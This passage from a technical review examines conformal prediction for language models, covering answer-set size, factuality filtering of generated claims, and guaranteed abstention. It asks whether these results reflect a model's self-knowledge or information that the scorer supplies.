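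Some of that reduction may come from removing duplicates, which the likelihood rules can do and First-K does not, rather than from the model's confidence. If a model answers "George Eliot" eight times, First-K counts eight answers, while a rule that removes duplicates counts one. This matters most for short answers, which are more likely to repeat.

The number of wasted samples is a fairer comparison, because it includes the rejected ones. Quach and colleagues count how many samples each rule takes after an acceptable answer has appeared. On the tasks with longer outputs, X-ray reports and news summaries, First-K produced sets of competitive size, but it took too many samples on easy inputs and too few on hard ones. The rule that stops when the single best answer has a high enough likelihood wasted far fewer samples. The likelihoods therefore helped to determine when to stop, which is a form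 of discrimination. They came from the answering model, though a separate predictor of difficulty might have worked as well.

Several papers make a weaker argument, which relies on average set size falling as α rises. This happens with any scorer, because a higher α lowers the threshold and a lower threshold can only remove answers. With random scores and four options, the average size is 4(1 − α), which falls from 3.6 at α = 0.1 to 2.8 at α = 0.3. Ye's finding that average size falls steadily on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a related benchmark, therefore doesn't validate set size as a measure of uncertainty, although Ye concludes that it does. A useful validation would have to hold α fixed and check whether the questions with larger sets are the ones the model gets wrong.

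Li and colleagues report the same decline, but they also vary the score while holding the model fixed. Their full score combines the model's uncertainty about the wording of an answer, the answer's similarity to the other samples, and the number of samples that mean the same thing. Different versions of this score produced nearly the same coverage but noticeably different average set sizes. So a set can be large because the score makes poor use of the information in the model's samples, and a better score would shrink it without changing the model.

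They also found that merging near-identical answers made the sets smaller. Before merging, "Paris" and "The city is Paris" count as two candidates, although the difference between them doesn't reflect uncertainty about the answer. In free text, set size therefore depends partly on how much the model varies its wording, and comparing two models by set size could penalise the one that varies it more.

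### Set size as a measure of information

The comparison between Models A and B has a theoretical counterpart in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026), which examines how much extra information shrinks a set when coverage stays the same. The analysis starts with a penalty equal to the set's size, with 1/λ added if the set misses the right answer, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller λ increases the penalty for a miss.

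If an answer has probability p of being right, including it adds a penalty of 1 and leaving it out adds an average penalty of p/λ. The best set therefore contains every answer with a probability of at least λ, which is how a conformal threshold on probabilities works. The lowest possible average penalty, called conformal entropy, is the sum of the smaller of these two penalties over all answers. The conformal mutual information, I_λ, is the amount by which a new piece of information reduces conformal entropy.

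Zhang and Bates prove that the reduction in average set size lies between two values of I_λ, give or take error terms for inaccurate probabilities and differences in coverage. The upper value uses the probability cut-off from before the new information arrived, and the lower value uses the cut-off from afterwards.

Model B's marks can serve as the new information. Based on the rankings alone, the first, second and third answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the cut-off for 90% coverage is 0.2. At λ = 0.2, the three answers contribute 1, 1 and 0.5, for a total of 2.5. With the marks, the total is 1 for an easy question and 3 for a hard one, an average of 2. So the upper value is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

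The marks raise the cut-off to 0.4 because the first two answers on hard questions each have a probability of 0.4. At λ = 0.4, the average penalty is 1.75 with or without the marks, so the lower value is 0. The error terms are zero because the probabilities are exact and both methods have 90% coverage. The actual reduction, from 2 answers to 1.5, is 0.5, the top of the range from 0 to 0.5.

Averaging I_λ over all values of λ between 0 and 1 gives Shannon mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. For Model B's marks, it is about 0.4 bits. Set size at one error level depends only on values of λ near the cut-offs, so two signals with the same Shannon information can reduce set size by different amounts. In a simulation by Zhang and Bates, one such signal shrank the sets more at coverage above 60%, and another shrank them more at low coverage.

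The theorem applies to classification with a fixed list of labels, and it covers two scores. One is the probability score from the solubility example. The other, called APS, adds up the probabilities of an answer and all the more likely ones, with some randomisation, and the theorem's bounds are generally looser for it. The version of the theorem that averages over calibration sets assumes that the data are independent draws from the same source, that the scores do not tie, and that very small probabilities for the right label are sufficiently rare.

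The error term for inaccurate probabilities could be a serious problem for language models. It depends on the true probability of every answer, which nobody knows for real questions. Zhang and Bates tested the theory on 11 synthetic, image and tabular datasets, none of which involved a language model. On the real datasets, they had to use the classifiers' own probabilities in place of the true ones, and they describe the results as corroboration rather than strict validation.

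Still, the theorem supports interpreting a reduction in set size as a gain in information, if coverage is held fixed and the probabilities are reasonably accurate. It doesn't support using the absolute size of a set to measure what the model knows. The result also applies whatever the source of the extra information, so Model B's marks would count as the same gain if an outside classifier supplied them.

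### What set size leaves out

Set size is also a coarse measure. For a four-option question it can only be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, whereas the p-values of the options contain much more detail. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of this detail is lost.

Suppose two questions both get the answer set {D} at α = 0.05. On the first, the other three options have p-values of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.03, so two of them would have entered the set at α = 0.035. On the second, all three have p-values of 0.01. Set size at α = 0.05 doesn't show that D has much closer competitors on the first question. One summary that Chau and colleagues use averages the base-2 logarithm of the set size over all values of α, counting an empty set as a set of one. It gives 0.076 for the first question and 0.020 for the second, where higher means more uncertain.

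They tested such summaries on image classifiers by discarding the most uncertain predictions, measuring accuracy on the rest, and averaging that accuracy over discard rates from 0% to 90%. The table compares the logarithmic summary with set size at whichever α (0.01, 0.05 or 0.1) performed best, and with the best of three measures that use the classifier's original probabilities.

| Image dataset | Best set size | Summary of all p-values | Best measure from original probabilities |
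|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.1% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 84.3% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.1% | 86.9% |

The full set of p-values ranked predictions better than set size on all four datasets. But on three of them it did about as well as the original probabilities, which require no conformal procedure. With three alternative conformal scores, the classifier's top probability was a better guide on average than any of the five p-value summaries, in all seven combinations of dataset and model. Researchers can therefore often measure a model's discrimination directly from its probabilities.

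The choice of error level can remove the signal completely. Chau and colleagues used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten categories, to detect images from a different dataset. Set size had an AUROC of 82.8% for this task at α = 0.01, but exactly 50% at α = 0.1, the value that results when every set has the same size. The classifier's probabilities were the same in both cases.

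These results rest on the usual conformal assumptions and concern questions with a fixed list of labels. Chau and colleagues prove that when a model predicts a number instead, the p-values can lose all information about which inputs are more uncertain.

For example, suppose a language model estimates the birth years of historical figures, and the score is the size of its error in years. If the calibrated threshold is 12 years, every estimate gets a range of plus or minus 12 years. The p-values also decrease with distance from the estimate in the same way for every person, so a summary of the p-values alone is always the same. The model might be nearly certain about Napoleon and guessing about an obscure medieval abbot, but the ranges don't reflect this difference because the score uses only the model's estimate.

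The theorem requires that the calibration scores are all different, and that for every input the score can take any value from the smallest calibration score upwards. Absolute errors meet the second condition, as do errors divided by an estimate of how variable each case is, and some methods based on predicted quantiles can meet it. With the last two, the ranges can be wider for some inputs than for others, and their width can still carry information. The theorem rules out recovering that information from the p-values after discarding the scale on which the answers are measured. Ranges of constant width are therefore not evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge.

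Chau and colleagues also caution that their measures do not separate a model's ignorance from unpredictability in the answers. Even a perfect predictor with unlimited calibration data can have large sets if the same input has different right answers on different occasions. This can happen with an ambiguously worded benchmark question, where some annotators would mark A as correct and others D. A model that detected the ambiguity would divide its probability between the two options and might get the set {A, D}, but so might a model that could not tell which was right.

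## When false claims are filtered out, whose knowledge does the filtering?

The knowledge used to filter false claims out of a response comes from whatever scored the claims. The scorer may be the model that wrote the response, another model, or a small classifier with a copy of the relevant Wikipedia page. The guarantee is the same in all three cases, so retaining a large share of the claims is evidence about the answering model only if that model's own information produced the scores.

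### How the filter works

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, designed the method for long responses that mix true and false claims, such as biographies. Higher scores are better, and there are five steps:

1. The model answers each calibration prompt, and a splitter breaks each response into separate claims.
2. The scorer gives each claim a number, and a person marks the claim true or false.
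3. For each response, the user finds the lowest safe threshold, meaning the lowest one at which every claim that scores that high or higher is true.
4. The user sorts the safe thresholds from lowest to highest and picks one by the same rule as for answer sets. With 99 calibration responses and α = 0.1, it is the 90th.
5. In a new response, the procedure deletes every claim that scores below this threshold and merges the rest into a new text.

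Suppose a calibration response has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and the third and fifth are false. The lowest safe threshold is just above 0.70, the highest score of any false claim. This threshold also deletes the true claim at 0.60. If a response has no false claims, every threshold is safe, so its lowest safe threshold is the lowest possible score.

The guarantee is:

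P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The proof repeats the rank argument, with safe thresholds in place of the scores of right answers. A new response also has a lowest safe threshold, which is unknown. If the prompts are exchangeable, then with probability at least 1 − α this lowest safe threshold is no higher than the threshold in use, and the filter removes every false claim.

The guarantee applies to whole responses, averaged over prompts. At α = 0.1, one response in ten can still contain any number of false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a looser version that requires only a chosen share of the remaining claims to be true, but they found that it gained little.

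Conformal prediction usually produces a set of answers, but here the user gets a single text. Mohri and Hashimoto connect the two by treating each text as shorthand for the set of all statements that imply it. In one of their examples, the question is where Abraham Lincoln was born, and the full answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The answer "Kentucky" stands for a set that includes every more precise location in Kentucky, and it is correct because the full answer is in that set. Deleting details makes the set larger, and deleting everything produces the set of all possible statements, the counterpart of an answer set that lists all four options.

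An empty response satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims. The proof needs this, since some responses might otherwise have no safe threshold. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 wrote a biography of a Colombian high jumper, Luis Guillermo Rivera, with a birth date, a gold medal and a personal best. The filter deleted every claim. GPT-4 then wrote a final text that expressed uncertainty about the details and recommended a search engine. The prompt for this merging step told GPT-4 to admit that it didn't know enough whenever it received no facts, so the admission came from that instruction, even though it sounds like self-knowledge. The scores and threshold determined when the instruction applied.

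### Ten claims and four scorers

Suppose every response contains ten claims, each true with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Without a filter, 35% of responses (0.9¹⁰) are free of false claims. A user wants to raise this to 90% and has enough calibration responses to ignore sampling error.

If the scores are random, the filter keeps each claim with the same probability q. A given claim is both false and kept with probability 0.1q, so the target requires:

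(1 − 0.1q)¹⁰ ≥ 0.9, which gives q ≤ 0.105

The filter keeps only about one claim in ten and removes all ten claims from a third of responses. With a perfect scorer, which always scores true claims above false ones, the filter can keep every true claim, an average of nine per response.

A third scorer has partial information and marks half the claims as solid and half as shaky. The solid ones are always true, and the shaky ones are true 80% of the time. The filter can keep all the solid claims and, by the same calculation as before, about one in ten of the shaky ones, which is about 55% of all claims.

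The fourth scorer gives all ten claims in a response the same random number, so the filter keeps or deletes the response as a whole.

| Scorer | Claims kept | Responses with any claims left | Share of those with no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random number for each claim | 10% | 67% | 85% |
| A random number for each response | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| Solid and shaky marks | 55% | almost 100% | 90% |
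| Perfect | 90% | almost 100% | 100% |

All four scorers meet the 90% target. The two random scorers use no information about which claims are true, yet the second keeps 50% more claims than the first. It keeps more because several false claims in one response count as a single failure, so letting them through together causes fewer failures than spreading them across responses. But 85% of its responses are empty, and most of the others contain an error.

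Retention also depends on accuracy. If each claim were true with probability 0.99, then 90.4% of unfiltered responses would be free of errors, and the filter could keep everything even with random scores. Similarly, Model C had small answer sets because it was accurate. Retention also falls as responses get longer. When claims are 90% accurate, random scores allow the filter to keep about 35% of the claims in three-claim responses but only 3.5% in thirty-claim responses. A fair comparison of scorers therefore has to use the same responses and the same target.

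### Five ways to score GPT-4's claims

Mohri and Hashimoto made such a comparison. They took the first 50 prompts from each of FActScore (requests for biographies), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and MATH (mathematics problems). GPT-4 answered the prompts, split its responses into claims and merged the claims that remained after filtering. The researchers labelled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They counted subjective claims as acceptable and unverifiable ones as false.

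They tried five scorers:

- **Random:** each claim gets a random number.
- **Order of appearance:** earlier claims score higher.
- **Stated confidence:** GPT-4 rates each claim from 0 to 1.
- **Repeated sampling:** GPT-4 writes five more responses to the same prompt, then checks whether each one supports the claim (1), contradicts it (−1) or is unrelated (0). Stated confidence breaks ties.
- **Oracle:** the score is the true label, which gives an upper limit on performance.

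To test the guarantee, they split each dataset in half at random 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. With repeated sampling, the average share of error-free responses was very close to the target. As with coverage, this result doesn't show that the scores were any good. The standard deviation between splits, about nine percentage points, doesn't show this either. With 25 prompts in each half and no ties, the rank argument implies a standard deviation of about 11 points at a target of 80% and 7 points at 90% for any scorer.

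Retention is more informative. Mohri and Hashimoto single out repeated sampling as especially promising, and the table below shows its results. The share of unfiltered biographies with no false claims is given as 30% in one part of the preprint, about 25% in another, and 30% in the introduction to the published version.

| Dataset | Error-free before filtering | Error-free after filtering | Claims kept with repeated sampling | Most that uninformative scores could keep |
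|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25–30% | about 80% | about half | 29% |
| Natural Questions | 78% | about 93% | about three-quarters | 32% |
| MATH | about 75% | about 90% | about 90% | 40% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. Scores with no information about truth keep true and false claims with the same probability, q. If a response has at least one false claim, the filter removes all its false claims with probability at most 1 − q. For biographies, reaching 80% from a baseline of 30% therefore requires 0.3 + 0.7(1 − q) ≥ 0.8, so q can be at most 0.29. This limit holds however many claims the responses have and however the errors cluster. Fifty prompts per dataset is a small sample, but repeated sampling kept a share of claims so far above the limit that its scores must have separated many of GPT-4's true claims from its false ones.

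The scores also seem to have carried information about which responses were worse overall. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers replaced each score with its rank within the response, which makes the filter delete roughly the same percentage of every response. With ranks, the filter had to delete somewhat more claims on average. Being able to compare the original scores across responses therefore helped, just as Model B's easy and hard marks did.

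### Was it GPT-4's own knowledge?

Mohri and Hashimoto motivate their method by observing that a language model often "confidently knows" that some parts of its answer are correct. Repeated sampling offers some support for this. The score relies only on additional GPT-4 responses and GPT-4's comparison of them, without any reference text. If the model has invented a birth date, it may well invent a different one when sampled again.

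But agreement between samples may also reflect how well known the subject is. Most models will tend to give consistent answers about Napoleon and inconsistent ones about an obscure high jumper. The comparison has no scorer based on a different model's responses to the same prompts, so it can't show whether the information was specific to GPT-4. If such a scorer had filtered GPT-4's claims equally well, the scores would have shown only that some facts are hard for language models in general.

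The stated-confidence score is a weaker test of self-knowledge because the prompt defines confidence by how difficult a claim is to know in general. GPT-4 is supposed to give a 1 to obvious facts, such as the earth being round, and a 0 to claims that are very obscure or difficult for anyone to know, such as the birthdays of people who aren't notable. A model that knew an obscure birthday, and knew that it knew, would still have to give it a low score to follow the instructions.

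GPT-4 also didn't use the information when it wrote the original responses. In its biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, it stated a birth date and three award nominations as plainly as his profession. The filtered version kept the profession and dropped the rest. Researchers had to collect more samples, label claims by hand and set a threshold before the information had any effect on the text. In the terms used earlier, this is evidence of a signal that could support monitoring, but it isn't evidence of control.

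GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models have long since replaced it, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But the confounds apply equally to newer models.

### Scorers that read a reference text

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied a setting where the scorer needs much less knowledge of its own. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up relevant text and adds it to the model's prompt. The researchers assumed that the lookup always succeeds. For biographies of 601 people, the reference text was each person's Wikipedia page. For about 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, it was a long answer from the dataset, and for about 1,000 MATH problems, it was background material written by gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. In most of the scoring experiments, gpt-5-nano also wrote the responses, split them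 into claims and labelled the claims.

Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of scorer. The first is an entailment model, a small classifier trained to judge whether one text supports another. The best version scores how well the whole reference supports a single claim. It has no access to the answering model's probabilities, internal activity or alternative responses. The second kind is a language model that reads the reference and rates each claim. The researchers call this rating a "model confidence score", but in most of the experiments the model that gave it had not written the response. Instead, open models from the Qwen3, Llama and SmolLM2 families rated claims by gpt-5-nano.

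On the biographies, the whole-document entailment model matched or beat the language models. On MATH, the share of error-free responses was similar, but the language models kept more of the true claims and left fewer responses empty. This may be because a step in a calculation can be right without any sentence in the reference supporting it.

The entailment model was also much cheaper. Chen and colleagues put the saving at over 100 times, but their own estimates of the computation needed for 2,000 tokens of text give a wider range:

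| Model | Operations | Multiple of entailment model |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (entailment model) | 4.9 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.44 × 10¹³ | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.28 × 10¹³ | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 306 |

The saving is more than 100-fold only for DeepSeek-R1, the largest of the three language models. The ratios would be higher if a language model rated each claim five times and the ratings were averaged, as in several of the experiments.

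Larger language models were not consistently better scorers. The Llama models improved with size, the SmolLM2 models showed no clear pattern, and the Qwen3 models sometimes got worse. On one measure of usefulness, Qwen3-0.6B did as well as Qwen3-32B, which has over 50 times as many parameters. The reference probably supplied most of the facts used in scoring. Larger models generally retain more facts from training, so we would expect size to help if the scores depended mainly on those facts. When Chen and colleagues removed the reference, the filter generally kept fewer true claims.

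### Counting empty responses

The usual factuality measure counts an empty response as a success, so Chen and colleagues add several others. The non-empty rate is the share of responses with at least one claim left, and non-vacuous factuality is the share of those responses that contain no false claims. These are the last two columns of the ten-claim table. A scorer that gives each response one random number has a factuality of 90%, but only 15% of its responses are non-empty, and only 35% of those contain no false claims.

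A third measure, sufficient correctness, is the share of filtered responses that still contain enough to answer the question. A response can fail because of the filter or because the original text was inadequate. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues also calculate the share among only the responses that were sufficient before filtering. They report that this conditional share always matches or exceeds the plain one, which follows from dividing the same number of successes by an equal or smaller total. The size of the gap shows how often the original response was inadequate.

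At strict targets, the filtered responses were often empty, and every scorer lost many of the true claims. This is hard to avoid because, at a 95% target, the threshold can let false claims through in at most 5% of calibration responses. If 6% of them contain a false claim that the scorer rates as highly as any true one, the threshold has to rise to the top of the scale, which removes almost all claims from every response. A few confident mistakes can therefore make a scorer useless at a strict target, even if it is generally very good at separating true claims from false ones.

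Some of those apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. When Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 of the biography claims, the students agreed with gpt-5-nano on 76.5% and 77.0% of them, and with each other on only 73.0%. If gpt-5-nano wrongly labels a well-supported claim as false, that claim raises the response's lowest safe threshold just as a real error would. The guarantee is relative to the labels, so "90% factual" here means that gpt-5-nano would mark no claims as false in 90% of the filtered responses.

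A high non-empty rate with an entailment scorer shows that the reference contains the relevant facts and that the classifier can find them. It isn't evidence of self-knowledge in the answering model, because the classifier would work just as well on claims by a model with no information about its own reliability. The labels also depend on the reference, since gpt-5-nano marked a claim false if the reference did not support it. If the answering model correctly and confidently remembered a fact missing from the Wikipedia page, gpt-5-nano would have marked the claim false.

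In one experiment that comes closer to testing self-knowledge, gpt-oss-20b wrote the biographies, and either gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-8B rated the claims. The filter kept more true claims when gpt-oss-20b rated its own work, especially at moderate targets. This could mean that gpt-oss-20b had information about its own errors, or equally that it is better at checking any model's claims against a Wikipedia page. Having each model write biographies and rate both sets would help distinguish these explanations. All these results depend on well-matched calibration data, since Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee could fail with data from a different source or with false claims inserted into the responses.

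### When claims depend on one another

The filters described so far treat each claim as true or false by itself. This suits biographies, but a step in a calculation can be wrong because an earlier one was. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. James has 90 cards, of which 40 are water cards. He loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the task is to find the chance that a random card is a water card. The model correctly works out that 32 water cards remain, but then gives the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, without subtracting the 8 lost cards to get 96.

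In this example, lower scores are better, and the threshold is 0.156. The faulty step scores 0.473. The later steps that use the wrong total get scores of 0.043 or less, perhaps because each follows correctly from the one before. A filter that applied this threshold to each step separately would delete the mistake but keep the wrong answer based on it, which is 31% instead of 33%.

Deleting a true claim can also leave later steps without support. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, therefore propose a stricter standard. They call a text coherently factual if every claim follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4o draws a graph linking each claim to the ones it relies on, and the filter keeps a claim only if its risk score is low enough and all the claims it relies on are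 kept too. To calibrate the filter, the researchers find how high the risk threshold can go for each response before the remaining text stops being coherently factual, then apply the usual conformal rule.

The guaranteed minimum rate of coherent responses requires only exchangeability and calibration labels based on the text itself, so it holds even if the graphs are bad. Bad graphs make coherent text harder to find, so the filter deletes more. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also used labels that were easier to collect but relied on the graph being correct. On MATH, calibrating with these labels still met the targets when people judged the filtered texts directly.

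Under the stricter standard, retention also depends on how the claims build on each other. In the ten-claim example, suppose that each claim relies on the one before and is right with probability 0.9 if that one was right. A false claim now makes every later claim unusable, so even a perfect scorer can keep only the claims before the first error, an average of 5.9 out of ten instead of nine. This drop comes entirely from the structure of the argument, since the scorer is perfect in both cases. A user with no scores at all can meet the 90% target by keeping the first claim of every response and deleting the rest.

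Rubin-Toles and colleagues reached 90% coherent factuality on GPT-4's responses to MATH problems while keeping close to 80% of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter missed this stricter target, as expected, because its calibration labels ignore coherence. The coherent texts were also a better starting point for another attempt. GPT-4's error rate was 28% when it answered the questions unaided. When it was asked to complete the filtered text at α = 0.1, its error rate fell to 10.9% with the coherent filter and 16.6% with the ordinary one.

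Two sources of information contributed to these results. The risk scores came from repeated sampling, as in Mohri and Hashimoto's study, so they may partly reflect what GPT-4 knew about its own claims. The graphs came from GPT-4o and indicate which claims rely on which, not which are wrong. A better graph could therefore raise retention without any change in GPT-4's self-knowledge. (For biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and some contained loops, because the facts of a person's life mostly don't follow from one another.)

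Cheung and colleagues use a simpler rule that needs no graph. Their method keeps every step of the response before the first one whose risk score exceeds the threshold. In the card problem, it keeps the first two steps and sends the rest for repair, which produces the right answer. The usual conformal guarantee applies, so the probability that the kept steps contain a labelled error is at most α.

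They also checked whether scorers with better discrimination kept longer openings. At α = 0.05 they often did, but sometimes a scorer with a higher AUROC for individual steps kept less. AUROC weights every pair of right and wrong steps equally, but the effect of a scorer's mistake on this filter depends heavily on its position. A false alarm at the first step removes the whole response, while one at the last step removes only a single line. Many of the scorers that kept long openings at strict targets used process reward models, which are separate models trained to grade reasoning steps, so the long openings reflected the graders' knowledge at least as much as that of the models that wrote the steps.

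## Does guaranteed abstention show that a model knows when not to answer?

Guaranteed abstention doesn't by itself show that a model knows when not to answer. It is good evidence that a score separates right answers from wrong ones if the guarantee limits errors among the answers given, the limit is below the model's usual error rate, and the model still answers a substantial share of questions. A different guarantee, easily confused with this one, limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. A random number generator can meet that guarantee by making the model abstain on most questions, much as claim filtering can meet its target with empty responses.

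### Two limits on wrong answers

Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, and a user wants a limit of 10%. This can mean either of two things:

P(the model answers and is wrong) ≤ 0.1

P(the model is wrong, given that it answers) ≤ 0.1

The first limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including the ones the model declines, and the second applies to wrong answers as a share of the answers given.

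Suppose the score is a random number. The model can meet the first limit by answering a random 25% of questions. It gets 40% of those wrong, which is 10% of all questions. The answers are no more reliable than they would be without abstention, but a user who hears "at most 10% wrong" might trust them.

The same model can meet the second limit only by almost never answering, because a random selection of its answers contains 40% errors on average, however small the selection is. A perfect score, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one, allows far more answers under both limits.

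| Score | Limit of 10% applies to | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All questions | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Random | Answers given | almost none | almost none | – |
| Perfect | All questions | 70% | 10% | 14% |
| Perfect | Answers given | 67% | 7% | 10% |

The last column is the fourth divided by the third, so the first limit can also be informative if the answer rate is known. If this model keeps wrong answers to 10% of all questions while answering more than 25% of them, fewer than 40% of its answers are wrong, so its score must discriminate. But a model that is right on 95% of questions meets both limits by always answering, whatever its score.

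As with small answer sets, the discrimination could come from a separate classifier that recognises hard questions.

### Limiting wrong answers among all questions

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, give the first guarantee. Higher scores are better, and the model answers if its score reaches a threshold. They choose the lowest threshold for which

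(wrong answers given on the calibration questions + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold can let through up to nine wrong answers, because (9 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.1. The extra one in the numerator allows for a wrong answer to the new question.

The proof adapts the exchangeability argument for answer sets. If a threshold allowed wrong answers on at most 10 of all 100 questions, including the new one, the new one would get a wrong answer at most 10% of the time. The real threshold is at least as high, because it is set by counting the new question as a wrong answer, and raising a threshold can only remove wrong answers. With random scores and the 60%-accurate model, this rule answers 25% of new questions on average, as in the table.

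*Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) points out that the procedure changes only the rule for abstaining, not the model's outputs. The "I don't know" therefore comes from the threshold.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested three scores with Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. The match count is how many of ten randomly sampled answers Gemini judges to agree with its most likely answer. For the expected match count, they prompt Gemini once for this number and average its possible replies, weighted by their probabilities. The third score is the log-probability of the answer itself.

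The questions were trivia from TriviaQA and puzzles from Temporal Sequences, which ask when a person could have visited a place, given where others saw them during the day. The table shows the results with the largest calibration sets, 800 and 3,200 questions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Dataset and target | Score | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
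|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 0% | – |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 35% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 46% | 6.2% | 14% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 60% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 67% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 39% | 3.8% | 10% |

All six rows meet their targets, but they differ widely in how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. When Gemini answered nearly every question, it was wrong on roughly 20% of the trivia questions and 12% of the puzzles. On the puzzles, the match count separated right from wrong very well, reducing the error rate among the answers given from 12% to 3%, while the log-probability barely separated them.

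On the trivia questions, the expected match count did no better than random numbers. Gemini declined 65% of the questions, and about 20% of its remaining answers were wrong, the same as before. With only 200 test questions, that figure could easily be off by five percentage points, but it shows no sign that Gemini was declining the right questions. At a looser target of 20%, the same score let Gemini answer 88% of the questions, and 16% of its answers were wrong. The score apparently helped to identify the worst answers but not to choose among the rest.

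The match count failed for another reason. It takes only whole numbers from 0 to 10, so many questions tie at the top. With a 10% target, even the highest count evidently let through too many wrong answers, so the only threshold left was one no question could reach. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between samples can't reveal when the model is completely sure of a wrong answer.

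### Limiting errors among the answers given

The second guarantee is harder to prove because a stricter threshold can raise the error rate. If a model gives ten answers, one of them wrong, and a stricter threshold removes a right one, the error rate rises from 10% to about 11%. The argument for the first guarantee fails here because it relies on the number of wrong answers, which a stricter threshold never increases.

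*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) solves this for a batch of new questions. "Alignment" here means only that an output meets the user's standard, such as matching a reference answer. The method splits the labelled questions in two. It uses one part to train a small predictor that gives higher scores to outputs more likely to be correct, and the other part for calibration.

Each new answer gets a p-value, calculated as for answer sets but counting only the wrong calibration answers that score at least as high. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many significance tests at once, then selects which answers to give. In effect, it estimates how many wrong answers in the new batch are above a threshold, divides that by the total number of new answers above it, and uses the lowest threshold at which this ratio is at most α.

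For example, suppose there are 600 calibration questions and 500 new ones, and 11 wrong calibration answers score above a threshold. The estimated number of wrong answers above the threshold in the new batch is 500 × 12/601, or about 10. With α = 0.1, the threshold is acceptable only if at least 100 new answers score above it. For the 60%-accurate model with random scores, only about 23 answers would score above it, so the estimated error rate would be 43% and the threshold would fail.

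If the questions are exchangeable and no scores tie, the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α. This rate is the share of selected answers that are wrong, averaged over batches. A batch with no selected answers counts as zero.

Under that convention, a rule could answer every question in a quarter of the batches and none in the others. For the 60%-accurate model, its false discovery rate would be 0.25 × 40% = 10%, although 40% of its answers would be wrong. A low false discovery rate is therefore good evidence of discrimination only if most batches get some answers. Gui and colleagues prefer this measure to the error rate pooled over all answers partly because, if every answer is wrong, a rule can control the pooled rate only by never answering.

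The experiments tested two older open models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, on trivia questions and on questions about a passage. The predictor was usually a logistic regression whose inputs included the similarity among 20 sampled answers and the probability the model assigned to its answer being true. On TriviaQA, LLaMA-2 was wrong on just under 25% of questions. With a 5% target, the procedure selected about half of its right answers, so roughly 39% of all questions were answered. This reduced errors while leaving a substantial share of questions answered, so the predictor's score did help separate right answers from wrong ones. OPT-13B was wrong about half the time, and the procedure selected almost none of its answers at the same target.

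Gui and colleagues say that, intuitively, the model lacks confidence in the unselected cases, "knowing they do not know". Their results only weakly support this description. For OPT-13B, the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true was one of the least useful inputs to the selection procedure. When it was the only input, the procedure selected almost nothing at low error targets, as in the example with random scores. Selecting answers directly by this estimate, without calibration, gave more errors than the target for both models.

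The procedure also worked for a model that wrote chest X-ray reports and gave no estimate of its own correctness. The predictor used information from the model's behaviour, namely how similar its repeated reports were, but a logistic regression trained on labelled examples turned this into a decision.

In one of Gui and colleagues' trivia examples, the threshold for selecting an answer was 0.388. LLaMA-2 credited de Havilland with the Hastings and Herald aircraft, which Handley Page made. The predictor gave this answer a score of 0.083, so it was not selected. The predictor gave "Kit Kat Klub" 0.505, which was enough for selection, but the automatic check marked the answer wrong because the reference answer was spelled "KitKat", so an apparent selection error can be a labelling error.

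### Results from seven open models

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses one threshold for all future questions. Lower scores are better, so an answer passes if its score is low enough. For each possible threshold, the method counts the calibration answers that pass and the errors among them, then calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. It picks the highest threshold whose bound is at most α. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

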